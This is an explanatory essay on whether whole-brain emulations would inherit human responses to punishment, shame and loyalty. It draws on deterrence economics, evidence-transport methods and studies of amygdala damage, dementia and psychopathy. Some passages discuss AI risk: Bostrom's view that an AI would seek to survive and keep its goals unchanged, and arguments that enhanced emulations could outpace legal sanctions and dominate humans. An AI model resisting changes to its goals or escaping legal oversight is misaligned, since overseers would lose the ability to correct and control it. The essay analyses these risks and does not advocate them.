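# Whether Whole-Brain Emulations Would Inherit Human Susceptibility to Punishment, Shame and Social Sanction

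## Brain emulation and the human responses it might carry over

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer. The copy, called an emulation, would be a computer model detailed enough to behave as that person would. The person copied is called the template. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls these copies "ems" and works out what an economy full of them might look like.

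Any society that contained emulations would have to govern them. Human societies govern their members largely through sanctions, the penalties others impose on rule-breakers, from prison and fines to disapproval and exclusion. Sanctions work partly because people already have responses that courts can rely on and don't have to create. People dread prison, learn from fines, feel ashamed when colleagues find out what they did, and often stay loyal to friends and employers even when they could gain by cheating.

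The inheritance claim is that an emulation would respond to sanctions much as the person it was copied from did, so evidence about people would apply to it. Lawmakers could then start from what they already know about police, contracts and reputations. If the claim is wrong, familiar threats would have unknown effects on an emulation, even though it had a human's manner and memories.

### How an emulation would be made

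*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) briefly describes brain emulation as automatically scanning a brain, decoding its circuitry, and generating a runnable simulation that corresponds one-to-one with the brain's functions and has a virtual or real body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the whole field, gives a longer account.

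Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, because anatomy alone does not reveal how fast or how strongly each cell responds. The next stage destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope, finely enough to show individual synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another). Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

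Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces the recorded activity. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sights and sounds and turns its output into movement or speech. The body must also supply hormones and other chemical signals. The model's connections must keep changing with experience, as a living brain's do, because learning depends on these lasting changes, called plasticity.

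Nobody has imaged a whole human brain in enough detail to emulate it. The largest piece imaged in that detail, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the brain. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it. When the data were first released, experts had fully checked 104 of the cells, which took more than three and a half hours each. A scan of a complete human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

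A model can have as many neurons as a human brain without reproducing any particular person's brain. The Digital Twin Brain, one of the models Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has 86 billion simulated neurons and runs 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders based the wiring on medical scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres across, and estimated the probability of a connection between any two blocks. After training, the model predicted volunteers' emotional ratings of pictures moderately well (a correlation of 0.655). But its wiring is too coarse to hold one person's memories or a record of whom that person would be ashamed to face.

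In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a human emulation a few decades away. In September 2026, IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* still described copying a single human brain as beyond current technology. All evidence on how emulations would respond to punishment is therefore indirect.

### How an emulation differs from a trained AI model

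A trained AI model learns its behaviour from data and rewards. It may behave very like a person, but for different reasons than an emulation would. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a system that matches the original's outputs, and an emulation as one that matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. An emulation therefore behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons.

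Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Max Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour, but that they do not process information with a brain's architecture.

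The same contrast applies to shame. A language model that apologises after a rebuke may have learned to do so from human writing, or from graders who rewarded apologies. Someone would have to test whether the rebuke also changes what the model does next week, in a setting unlike its training. An accurate emulation would apologise through a copy of whatever makes the person it was copied from apologise, and that copy should also work in situations nobody has tested. Institutions need this kind of reliability because most crimes and betrayals happen in circumstances that nobody has tested in advance.

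This advantage depends on how accurately the emulation copies the brain. In discussing a large model of rat cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. A model can therefore match the recordings and still have the wrong mechanism. An emulation with that fault would be closer to the diary model than its builders supposed, and they might not find out until it was used in a situation that the recordings did not cover.

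### Four responses that often go under one name

The general case for expecting something useful in a copied brain is that, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, evolution shaped the brain to put strong constraints on human behaviour so that people can learn from society and take part in it. "Human nature" is too loose a term for testing this broad claim, because at least four different responses help to keep people within rules.

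*Fear of a penalty* comes before the penalty. Biologists usually explain fear as a defence against predators and other dangers that readies the body to freeze, flee or fight before the harm arrives. Criminal law uses fear in an unusual way, because the danger is years away and the offender knows of it only through words.

*Learning from a penalty* means changing behaviour after receiving one. An animal that keeps repeating a harmful mistake leaves fewer offspring, so this ability is probably very old. Fruit flies have a form of it, since males form aversive memories of courtship after females reject them (Zanichelli et al.). Fear of a penalty and learning from one can occur separately. A driver may dread a fine without ever having had one, and another may slow down without dread at the corner where a camera caught him.

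*Shame and the pain of exclusion* both depend on a person's standing with others. Shame is the unpleasant emotion people feel when others value them less, or might soon. On one common account, early humans relied on companions for food, defence and care in illness, so losing their esteem was dangerous, and shame steered people away from whatever would cause that loss. The pain of exclusion would have kept people close to a group they could not survive without. A person can feel the pain of exclusion without shame, as when colleagues shun a whistleblower who is proud of what she did.

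*Loyalty* is a willingness to make sacrifices for a particular person or group. It may have evolved because allies who could count on one another did better at sharing food and fighting rivals. Loyalty doesn't depend on sanctions and often holds when nobody is watching. It can also lead people to defy the law, as when a gang member goes to prison rather than testify.

These histories are reconstructions, and biologists dispute them, perhaps most of all the one for loyalty. Whatever the correct history, a response that evolved for certain triggers may stay inactive in an emulation that never encounters them.

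The question here is how emulations would behave, although words like "fear" and "shame" also suggest inner experience. A legislator who wants to know whether a fine will stop an emulation from stealing has to predict what it will do, but doesn't have to decide whether it feels anything. Researchers already set such questions aside. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forecasting memo that draws on the survey, leaves out moral status.

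### Three conditions for inheritance

For an emulation to respond to sanctions as its template did, three things have to hold.

Some writers assume by definition that an emulation works as a human brain does. Caspar Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* assumes that emulations are functionally equivalent to human brains. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the term for a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. These are reasonable starting points for asking what emulations would do to the world, but an engineer would have to achieve what the definitions assume.

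A connectome, or wiring diagram of the brain, will probably not be enough for emulation. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, says that it holds too little information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and imaging of the whole organism as it behaves. Current models mostly leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They may also leave out too many kinds of cell. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a mouse experiment in which researchers used light to reactivate the cells that store a fear memory. The resulting fear state involved coordinated activity between neurons and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell.

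A faulty emulation might lose one human response and keep the others. If its neural connections could not change, it might dread a penalty but never learn from one. If it had a crude body, it might know it was in danger but have no racing heart. Loyalty depends on memories of particular people, so damage to those memories could weaken it without affecting fear.

An emulation would show inherited human responses only if its situation still triggered them. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica of a brain can behave in unintended ways if it gets different inputs, and they compare it to identical twins, whose lives can go very differently. An emulation's inputs would be very different. Oesterheld notes that it would have no biological body and could travel over a network, and that anyone with the hardware could copy it any number of times or speed up its thinking. In the world that Hanson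 expects, emulations live mostly in comfortable virtual surroundings where direct violence is impossible. They also make copies that end after a short task, and they see the ending as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death. In that world, even a perfect copy of the human fear of death might rarely be triggered.

New surroundings could also strengthen a response. Oesterheld quotes a forecast by Hanson that emulations would be poor and would therefore drift back towards the values of farming societies, with "a stronger sense of honor and shame" than people have today. This guess about culture depends on another guess, about wages, and Oesterheld calls predictions of this kind very difficult. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every change of setting would weaken the effect of sanctions.

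Emulations would keep the human susceptibility to punishment and shame only if nobody later removes the mechanisms behind it. An emulation is software, and its owner, its employer, a government or the emulation itself might want to change it. Hanson thinks brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. That would rule out redesigning a mind from the ground up, but a tweak might be enough to turn down a single emotion such as fear or shame. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows for emulations that modify themselves, and its large risks include a copied person who is both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Fear would also become rarer among emulations, without anyone editing them, if employers copied only the workers who worry least.

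The three conditions could fail at different times. Engineers could check the first when an emulation starts running. The second depends on laws and living conditions, which can change from year to year, and the third must hold for as long as anyone has both the means and a motive to interfere. The inheritance claim could therefore be true of the first emulations but not their later copies, or of shame but not fear.

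### Having a disposition and being deterred

Even if all three conditions hold and an emulation fears prison exactly as its template did, the threat of prison may not stop it from committing fraud. Fear of prison is a disposition, a standing tendency to react in a certain way. Deterrence is the prevention of an act by the expectation of a sanction, and it also depends on the offender's beliefs and on what the offender stands to gain.

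A simple model from the economics of crime separates the parts. Let *b* be what a person expects to gain from an offence, *p* the chance, in that person's own estimate, of suffering the penalty, and *c* how bad the penalty would be for them. The threat deters when

*p* × *c* > *b*.

Suppose a person could gain 100 from a fraud, and the penalty would be as bad for them as losing 1,000. If they estimate a 5% chance of punishment, the expected loss is 50, so they commit the fraud. If they estimate a 20% chance, the expected loss is 200 and they hold back, even though their fear of prison is the same in both cases.

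A faithful copy would inherit most of what goes into *c*, along with the template's habits in judging risks, but not the template's circumstances, which determine the actual risks. For example, a copy that expects to end this evening has little reason to worry about a trial next spring, unless it cares what happens to the other copies of the same person.

Deterrence can also occur without a disposition to fear punishment. A company has no fear, yet a large enough fine can change its conduct because its managers compare the fine with the profit. An emulation whose owner had edited out its fear might obey the law for the same reason, as long as it still had something to lose. An employee who never steals, meanwhile, may be acting out of loyalty and not responding to any threat, so a good record is not evidence that threats work.

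Two kinds of evidence therefore bear on the inheritance claim, and neither can replace the other. Studies of brains and bodies can show which parts a copy would need in order to fear a penalty or feel ashamed. To measure how much fraud a five-year sentence prevents, researchers have to vary the penalty or the chance of being caught and count the offences, and so far they have been able to do this only with people.

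## The argument that human evidence applies to emulations

The case for applying the results of human studies to emulations has four steps:

1. People respond to sanctions as they do because of how their brains work and the circumstances they are in.
2. An accurate emulation works as its template's brain did, so it starts out with the template's motives.
3. Studies of people show how strongly those motives respond to different sanctions.
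4. The same studies therefore predict how emulations would respond, after an adjustment for whatever differs between emulations and the people studied.

### Why a copy would start with its template's motives

The step about motives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. Much of the paper is about his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. Human minds differ very little by comparison. Bostrom points out that even two people who seem as different as the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains with the same types of neuron, arranged in the same layers and bathed in the same chemicals.

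He also compares an artificial mind with an intelligent alien. The alien evolved, so it would not be surprising if it wanted food and avoided injury. If its species is social, it may also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, so public disgrace might mean nothing to it.

Bostrom sees three ways to predict what such a mind would do. If its designers knew how to give it a goal, it will pursue that goal. If they copied it from a person, it may have that person's motives. Whatever its goals, it will probably try to survive and to keep those goals unchanged, because otherwise it is less likely to achieve them.

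A large enough fine could therefore deter a sand-counting machine, as it does a company. But disapproval would influence the machine only if it led to the loss of something the machine needed for counting, and the machine would have no reason to behave well when it was sure nobody would find out. Shame and loyalty often restrain people even then. Copying a person would reproduce both, even if nobody knew how they work.

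Bostrom calls this "predictability through inheritance". He writes that an emulation "might inherit" its template's motives, and might keep some of them even after enhancement made it far more intelligent, but that its goals "could easily become corrupted" during uploading, operation or enhancement. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, describes the emulation without qualification as starting out as an exact replica of the original personality, including its internal value system. This conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that the emulation is a one-to-one copy.

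In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) gives a reason that depends less on definitions. He compares uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding the program itself. Similarly, modellers would need a good enough model of each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, and a record of how the units connect, but not a theory of how billions of units together make someone ashamed. If every unit in the model responds as the real one did, the whole should behave in broadly the same way.

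Hanson thinks that if the unit models are not good enough, near-copies that fail on "important details like hormonal regulation of emotions" would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. An employer would quickly notice such a failure. A more serious problem for the inheritance claim would be a copy that talks normally, does its job well and feels much less shame than its template did, because an employer might never notice the difference, or might notice and not mind.

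### Hanson's use of ordinary social science

*The Age of Em* assumes that working emulations exist and applies to them what Hanson, on the book's website, calls "standard theories from many physical, human, and social sciences". Reviewing the book in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Seth Baum (2017) welcomed this approach because most people who write about uploading come from physical science, computer science or philosophy. But he found some of the extrapolation strained, such as Hanson's claim that emulations would gain from crowding together in cities, for which the book cited a magazine-style article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum agreed that emulation cities might be large for reasons similar to those that make Amazon's data centres large, but argued that the size of the data centres does not establish that the cities would be large.

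In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he based his claim that emulations would cluster on urban economics, which he has taught. Economists understand in some detail what pulls businesses together and what pushes them apart. Congested travel is one of the main forces pushing them apart, and emulations would suffer far less from it. Most of the forces pulling businesses together would remain strong, so he thinks the prediction is quite safe.

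This is a good defence of the prediction about cities, because it is based on the causes and on which of them the new setting would change. But the prediction hardly depends on the inheritance claim. Crowded roads push firms apart whether or not their employees can feel ashamed, and cheap travel would bring together almost any workers who had business together. Hanson would need to know much more about what goes on inside an emulation to predict that a public reprimand would stop it from padding its expenses.

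In a post for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson's whole book tacitly assumes an extreme version of the view that "ems are just as human as you or me". In another Econlib post (2016), he argued that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers that. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, and says that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong.

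Results from human experiments may not hold for any emulation if emulations are less human than Hanson supposes. The selection of unusual people is a separate objection. If employers choose such people to emulate, the average emulation's response will differ from the average human's, even if every copy responds exactly as its template did.

### When evidence can move between populations

Transport of evidence means using a causal finding from one population to predict what will happen in another. *External Validity* (2014), by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, explains when this is legitimate. In one of its examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities,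 the researchers can average the effects measured in Los Angeles, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

In general, where *z* stands for a type of person and Σ means adding up over all the types:

effect in the new population = Σ (effect for type *z*) × (share of type *z* in the new population).

Suppose a company threatens to publish the names of employees who cheat on their expenses. Suppose also that the threat cuts the share who cheat by 20 percentage points among employees who are sensitive to what others think, and by 2 points among those who are not. If half the employees are sensitive, the average cut is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 points.

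Now suppose the company replaces them with emulations, 90% of which are copies of insensitive people. The average cut falls to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. The threat works only about a third as well as it did, even though each copy responds as the original person would. The formula therefore still applies to Caplan's robot-like workers, provided that the human studies included some people like them and that we know what share of the emulations are such workers.

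The formula fails if a given type responds differently in the two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim's condition is that once you know someone's type and whether the sanction applies to them, knowing their population does not help you predict their behaviour any better. In the Los Angeles example this is plausible because human bodies work the same way in both cities. For emulations, it is plausible only if copying the brain preserves the way it works.

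Suppose sensitive emulations cut their cheating by only 5 points, perhaps because some hormone was modeled poorly. The true average is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 points, but the formula still gives 3.8. If half the emulations were sensitive, the error would be larger, with a true average of 3.5 points and a formula result of 11. The human data would not reveal the error, so someone would have to threaten emulations and measure how much less they cheat.

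The researcher also has to sort people into the right types. Pearl and Bareinboim warn against reweighting by a trait that is only correlated with the one that matters. Suppose, for example, that sensitive people blush when a colleague catches them in a mistake and insensitive people do not. Hanson suggested in 1994 that emulations might have more conscious control over their faces than people do, so perhaps none of them would blush. A researcher who sorted by blushing would then class every emulation as insensitive and predict a cut of 2 points. If half of them were still sensitive, the true cut would be 11 points.

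Some emulations might belong to a type that no human study has ever included, such as people who can restore themselves from a backup. Suppose that 30% of the company's emulations are of unfamiliar types, and that the rest are evenly divided between sensitive and insensitive. The familiar types contribute 0.35 × 20 + 0.35 × 2 = 7.7 points to the cut in cheating. If half of the unfamiliar emulations would cheat without the threat, the threat might stop all of those, or it might provoke the other half into cheating too. Their contribution could therefore be anything from plus 15 to minus 15 points, so the overall result lies somewhere between a cut of 22.7 points and a rise of 7.3.

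With a trained AI model whose responses nobody has measured, every type is unfamiliar. If half of such models would cheat without the threat, the threat could do anything from cutting the cheating rate by 50 percentage points to raising it by 50. Knowing the share of each type does not narrow this range, because there are no measured effects to weight.

The claim that human evidence applies "far better" to emulations means that researchers would have a reason, though a disputable one, to expect most effects measured in humans to hold in a copied brain. They could also use those measurements to guess how an untested AI model would respond, but the guess would lack that support.

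The advantage is limited to what researchers know before testing. Some researchers have already threatened AI models and recorded how the models responded. If emulations take decades to arrive, institutions may by then have much more direct evidence about AI models than about emulations. But a table made for one AI model may not fit the next one if the developer trained it differently.

### Inherited vices

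A faithful copy of a person would inherit other traits besides shame and loyalty. Mineault and colleagues discuss this alongside three reasons Bostrom gave in a 2014 book for thinking emulation a safer path to advanced AI than the alternatives. He argued that people have long experience of human minds and could understand emulated ones, that emulations should have human motives and values, and that the technology needs so much scanning and computing equipment that society would probably know in advance it was coming.

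Mineault and colleagues find all three arguments easy to criticise. People may be unable to reason about minds that run much faster than their own. Simple simulations might help to build better ones, making progress faster than expected. Inherited values are "a double-edged sword", because human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Humans fight wars, and they favour their own family, party, gender or race. Mineault and colleagues say that even copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values.

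They reply that emulations need only be safer than other advanced AI to be an improvement. People could reason about emulations with the intuitions they use for one another, and an emulation that failed might do so in a more human way.

Inheriting human vices would do little to make an emulation's response to sanctions harder to predict. Criminal law exists because people are aggressive and greedy, and many of the people in studies of punishment were there because they had committed crimes. A violent emulation would at least be a familiar sort of offender, so a legislator would know roughly what had worked on similar people, even if little had.

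The remedy that Mineault and colleagues prefer could do more damage to this argument than the vices. They propose copying selected human properties, such as the capacity for cooperation, and leaving out the known pitfalls. The result might well be safer, but the experimental evidence comes from people with the whole set of human motives, and these may depend on one another. For instance, a threat to someone's career works partly because the person is ambitious. An engineer who removed ambition and kept everything else would create a type of person that nobody has studied.

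### Copies that are human and still dangerous

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley makes a harsher objection. He expects uploads to have "all the same desires and drives as a human", and he thinks this is the problem, because having human desires is different from caring about other people's. Caring about another person's desires as if they were one's own is unusual enough to have a special name, love. Most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, but societies still need police and locks, and Dearnaley offers Stalin as an example of how badly a person can treat others.

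He grants that legal systems mostly keep people of ordinary ability in order, even though the police solve very few crimes less serious than murder. He doesn't expect this to last if emulations can become much more capable than everyone else. He would want an AI legal system at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation, and he thinks uploading without such a system is more dangerous than AI without uploading.

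Dearnaley rejects the hopeful suggestion that a virtual dictator would be content with a virtual palace. He argues that people also want power, security and the admiration of their near-peers, which they can get only by imposing their will on others.

Dearnaley accepts throughout that emulations would inherit human motives. He uses Hanson's method, predicting what an emulated tyrant would want from what human tyrants have wanted. But he disputes that human motives make an emulation safe.

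Both can be true under the deterrence model, *p* × *c* > *b*. The would-be fraudster who saw a 20% chance of a penalty as bad as losing 1,000 held back from a gain of 100. An emulation of that person might have enough extra ability to cut the chance of punishment to 2% and raise the gain to 500. It would fear prison exactly as much as before, but its expected loss would be only 20, so it would commit the fraud.

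So Dearnaley's objection is strongest against enhanced emulations, and much weaker against an emulation that thinks at about the level of its template. One safeguard he suggests for enhanced emulations is requiring changes that make them care more about others. Like selective copying, such changes might make them safer but also make the human evidence a poorer guide.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the researcher Daniel Eth's view that emulation is probably the best route to safe AI, especially if the people copied are unusually moral. It attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the objection that an emulation may turn out less moral than its template because its surroundings and abilities are so different. For example, a person who has never stolen may never have had a good opportunity, and an emulation of that person might have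 one. This objection also casts doubt on predictions of how emulations would behave that are based on human evidence.

If so, researchers would have to sort people by situation as well as temperament, so that the relevant human evidence about a suddenly powerful emulation came from people who had suddenly become powerful. Such people exist, and researchers could study how they respond to sanctions. That answers the objection for situations that people have been in, or ones reasonably close, but not for situations that are possible only for software.

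Everitt and colleagues also report a reply from Jilk and others, who favour AI designs inspired by the human brain because what we already know about human drives would help us anticipate the dangers. They argue that it will probably be hard to prove anything about the behaviour of *any* highly capable AI. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects emulation because it comes without guarantees, but it does not show that a person who behaved well in ordinary life will behave well as software running a thousand times faster.

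### Shared law and shared values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future minds will share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* he asks the reader to imagine having to emigrate. You would look for a country with people you liked, cheap goods, demand for your skills and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose one by how its people answered a survey of their values. He thinks you should judge future robots the same way, and prefer capable, law-abiding ones whatever else they want. In his view, a law that both sides can accept matters most in the long run.

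In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says how much similarity this requires. Humans have learned to keep the peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The strangers need to speak a language that others can translate, and to know what behaviour to expect from one another, but they "don't otherwise need to share our values".

If Hanson is right, emulations could keep contracts out of self-interest, so it matters less whether they feel shame. But someone still has to know which penalties would make keeping a contract worthwhile for them. Centuries of practice have given a rough answer for humans. If emulations inherit human responses to punishment, the same answer would work for them, at least at first. This would be useful even to someone who didn't care about emulations' values.

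Self-interest may stop being enough once one side is much stronger. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on this part of Hanson's view, begins with the point that a powerful creature seems to gain by taking a human's property whenever it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the human might produce with it. The essay's author had expected law to protect people only from AI about as weak as they are, but later became somewhat less pessimistic.

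In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson addresses a similar worry from the reviewer Steve Fuller, who points to how humans have treated other primates. Hanson expects emulations and biological humans to get along roughly as workers and retirees do now, under the same laws and financial institutions. Retirees keep their savings even though they are physically and socially weaker than the people who could take their money. But he admits that with enough change, emulations could come to see biological humans more as people see animals.

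The comparison with retirees also has a weakness. Workers have a selfish reason to protect pensions because they expect to grow old and draw them. An emulation may remember being a biological human, but it does not expect to become one again.

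## Patient and body studies of fear, shame and punishment

Evidence about humans applies to an emulation only if the emulation is an accurate copy, and no copy will be accurate in every detail. Engineers would therefore have to know which details fear and shame depend on. The best evidence comes from people who have lost part of the brain or some of the signals between brain and body, and from a few animal experiments. If people lose a response when they lose a structure, but otherwise stay much the same, a copy in which that structure works badly would probably lose the response too. If the response survives, a copy might have it without the structure.

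### Fear without an amygdala

The amygdala is a small structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. *Role of the Amygdala in the Complex Relationship Between Sleep and Anxiety* explains that it receives signals from the senses and from memory and, when danger looks serious enough, triggers bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat and behaviour such as freezing or avoidance.

A woman known to researchers as SM has no working amygdala because Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare genetic condition, destroyed it. Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation* describes how she laughs at horror films, grabs dangerous snakes and deals calmly with men wielding knives. She seems to understand what fear is, since an article from the British Psychological Society says she refers to fear and anxiety appropriately in conversation.

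In 2013 the neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein and his colleagues reported that SM and two other patients with the same disease all panicked after one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). They later said the sensations were completely new to them. The result surprised the researchers, one of whom had shown that the amygdala of a mouse can detect carbon dioxide directly. The patients probably panicked because they still had other sensors for the gas. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress*, a review of how the brain controls breathing, estimates that cells in the amygdala are about ten times less sensitive to carbon dioxide than those in the main sensing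 area of the brainstem.

All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with only 3 of the 12 people with intact amygdalas. If the damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked is 20 in 455, or about 4%. The researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala may hold panic back, but three patients are limited evidence for that. The conclusion that panic does not require an amygdala is much safer, because one person who panics without one is enough to establish it.

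Threats of punishment deter by making people dread what is coming, so the moments before inhaling matter more here than the panic afterwards. Popular Science's *Researchers Scare The Crap Out Of Patients Who Supposedly Can’t Feel Fear* (2013) reports that many of the people with intact amygdalas began to sweat just before inhaling, and their hearts sped up. The three patients showed no such anticipation, though they felt terror once they inhaled. A copy with a badly modelled amygdala might likewise plead for air when its simulated lungs failed, yet stay calm while a judge described the sentence it faced.

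The copy might still obey the law, since calculating the consequences can be enough to deter someone. SM was fearless when faced with snakes, films and knives, but none of those tests involved a fine or a prison term. The copy would lose the part of deterrence that works on people who haven't calculated the consequences.

The other two patients were identical twins, and a later experiment on them shows the risk of using a single case to judge what people can feel without an amygdala. Carbon dioxide acts on both the brain and the rest of the body, so Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, used isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that acts mainly outside the brain. It made both twins anxious. One had a full panic attack, with severe breathlessness and a sensation of choking. The other did not panic and reported no breathlessness,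 although the same dose left all 15 healthy women in a comparison group short of breath (four of them panicked). The twins reacted differently even though they had the same genes and their scans showed the same damage.

Urbach-Wiethe disease also does its damage slowly, so other parts of the brain may have had years to compensate, whereas a faulty emulation would have its fault from the moment it started running.

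### Embarrassment in frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia kills cells in the frontal and temporal lobes. *Loss of Cells—Loss of Self*, a review of its effects on emotion, reports that the disease at first spares many aspects of thinking and leaves simple emotional reactions relatively intact, but that it severely impairs more complex ones, such as embarrassment.

In *Role of right pregenual anterior cingulate cortex in self-conscious emotional reactivity*, Sturm, Sollberger and colleagues (2012) investigated which part of the brain embarrassment depends on. They had 27 patients and 33 healthy older people watch videos of themselves singing. According to UCSF (2011), the university where several of the researchers worked, healthy people's blood pressure and heart rate usually rise when they watch themselves sing the Temptations' "My Girl" in this karaoke task, and their breathing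 changes. The researchers measured these bodily reactions and visible behaviour, and compared both with the volume of each brain region.

The right pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, a thumb-sized area near the front of the brain, was the only region whose volume predicted the reaction. People with a smaller one reacted less, and this link was not specific to the patients. Everyone also watched a sad film, so the researchers could subtract any general dulling of emotion.

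This is a correlation, and dementia rarely damages one region alone. Embarrassment at a bad performance is also milder than the shame of being caught in a fraud by colleagues, though the two emotions are probably closely related. Brain-scan studies often group them together, and find that both shame and guilt are associated with activity in the left anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of one's own emotions.

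Patients can lose an emotional reaction and still be able to talk about it. In *Vicarious Embarrassment or “Fremdscham”*, patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia rated how embarrassed they would be in various situations. They reported as much embarrassment on their own behalf as healthy people did, and more on behalf of others. Their scores were associated with a tendency to apply social norms too rigidly, and the researchers concluded that the patients were relying on rules. In *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?*, Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2017) filmed patients' faces and measured their sweating as they made errors on a timed button-pressing task. Patients with the behavioural variant showed an impaired emotional reaction to their own mistakes.

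An interview would therefore be a poor way to check whether an emulation still had its template's sense of shame. The copy could know that people feel ashamed when they get caught stealing, and sincerely say that it would too, but lack the reaction that used to stop the template from stealing. The dementia studies suggest that such a mind is possible, and an employer might never notice that it differed from the template.

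*Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions* reviews why some patients with this dementia break social rules and the law, and the loss of self-conscious emotions such as embarrassment is among the causes it considers. But the disease damages a whole brain network, so the patients also have trouble controlling their behaviour and reasoning about right and wrong. These cases therefore don't show what share of the offences a working sense of embarrassment would have prevented, or how much worse an emulation without it would behave. Experiments that stimulate the brains of healthy people during games with penalties can come closer to isolating a cause.

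Brain damage may also weaken fear of what is coming. People's bodies often react when an experimenter tells them that something emotional is about to happen, even if they don't know whether it will be pleasant. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Diminished preparatory physiological responses in frontotemporal lobar degeneration syndromes*, found that this reaction is weaker in people with diseases of the frontal and temporal lobes. Like SM, these patients seem to lose some of their response before the event.

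This evidence partly supports the inheritance claim. Embarrassment depends on identifiable tissue, so an accurate copy of that tissue should reproduce it. But the same evidence shows that a small fault in the copy could remove embarrassment while leaving the mind competent and talkative, and tests of only memory and intelligence would miss the fault.

### Punishment and psychopathy

Some people respond badly to punishment without obvious brain damage. Clinicians define psychopathy as a combination of callousness, lack of empathy, grandiosity, manipulation of others and persistent aggression. Violent men with this diagnosis tend to start offending earlier than other violent men and to continue despite punishment by parents, teachers and courts.

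One explanation is that people with psychopathy barely register punishment. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists many similarities between psychopathy and amygdala damage. People in both groups sweat less while waiting for an unpleasant event, are slower to learn that a neutral signal predicts one, and are worse at recognising fear in other people's faces.

A brain-scanning experiment in *Punishment and psychopathy* (Gregory, Blair and colleagues, 2015) does not fit this explanation well. It included 12 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 with the personality disorder alone, and 18 men who had committed no offences. Their average IQs were about 90, 92 and 97 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

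Each man lay in a scanner and chose between two line drawings of animals or furniture. One drawing usually won 100 points and the other usually lost 100. After 20 or 25 rounds the two swapped without warning, and the man had to notice and switch his choice. For some pairs the feedback was always accurate, and for others it was misleading a fifth of the time.

The men with psychopathy switched as successfully as everyone else, but their brains reacted differently. When men in the other two groups lost points after the reversal, the posterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people adjust to unexpected outcomes, was less active than when they won. In the men with psychopathy it was more active, and activity in the right anterior insula also rose. Gregory and colleagues concluded that these men take in information about punishment and can use it, but process it in a highly atypical way.

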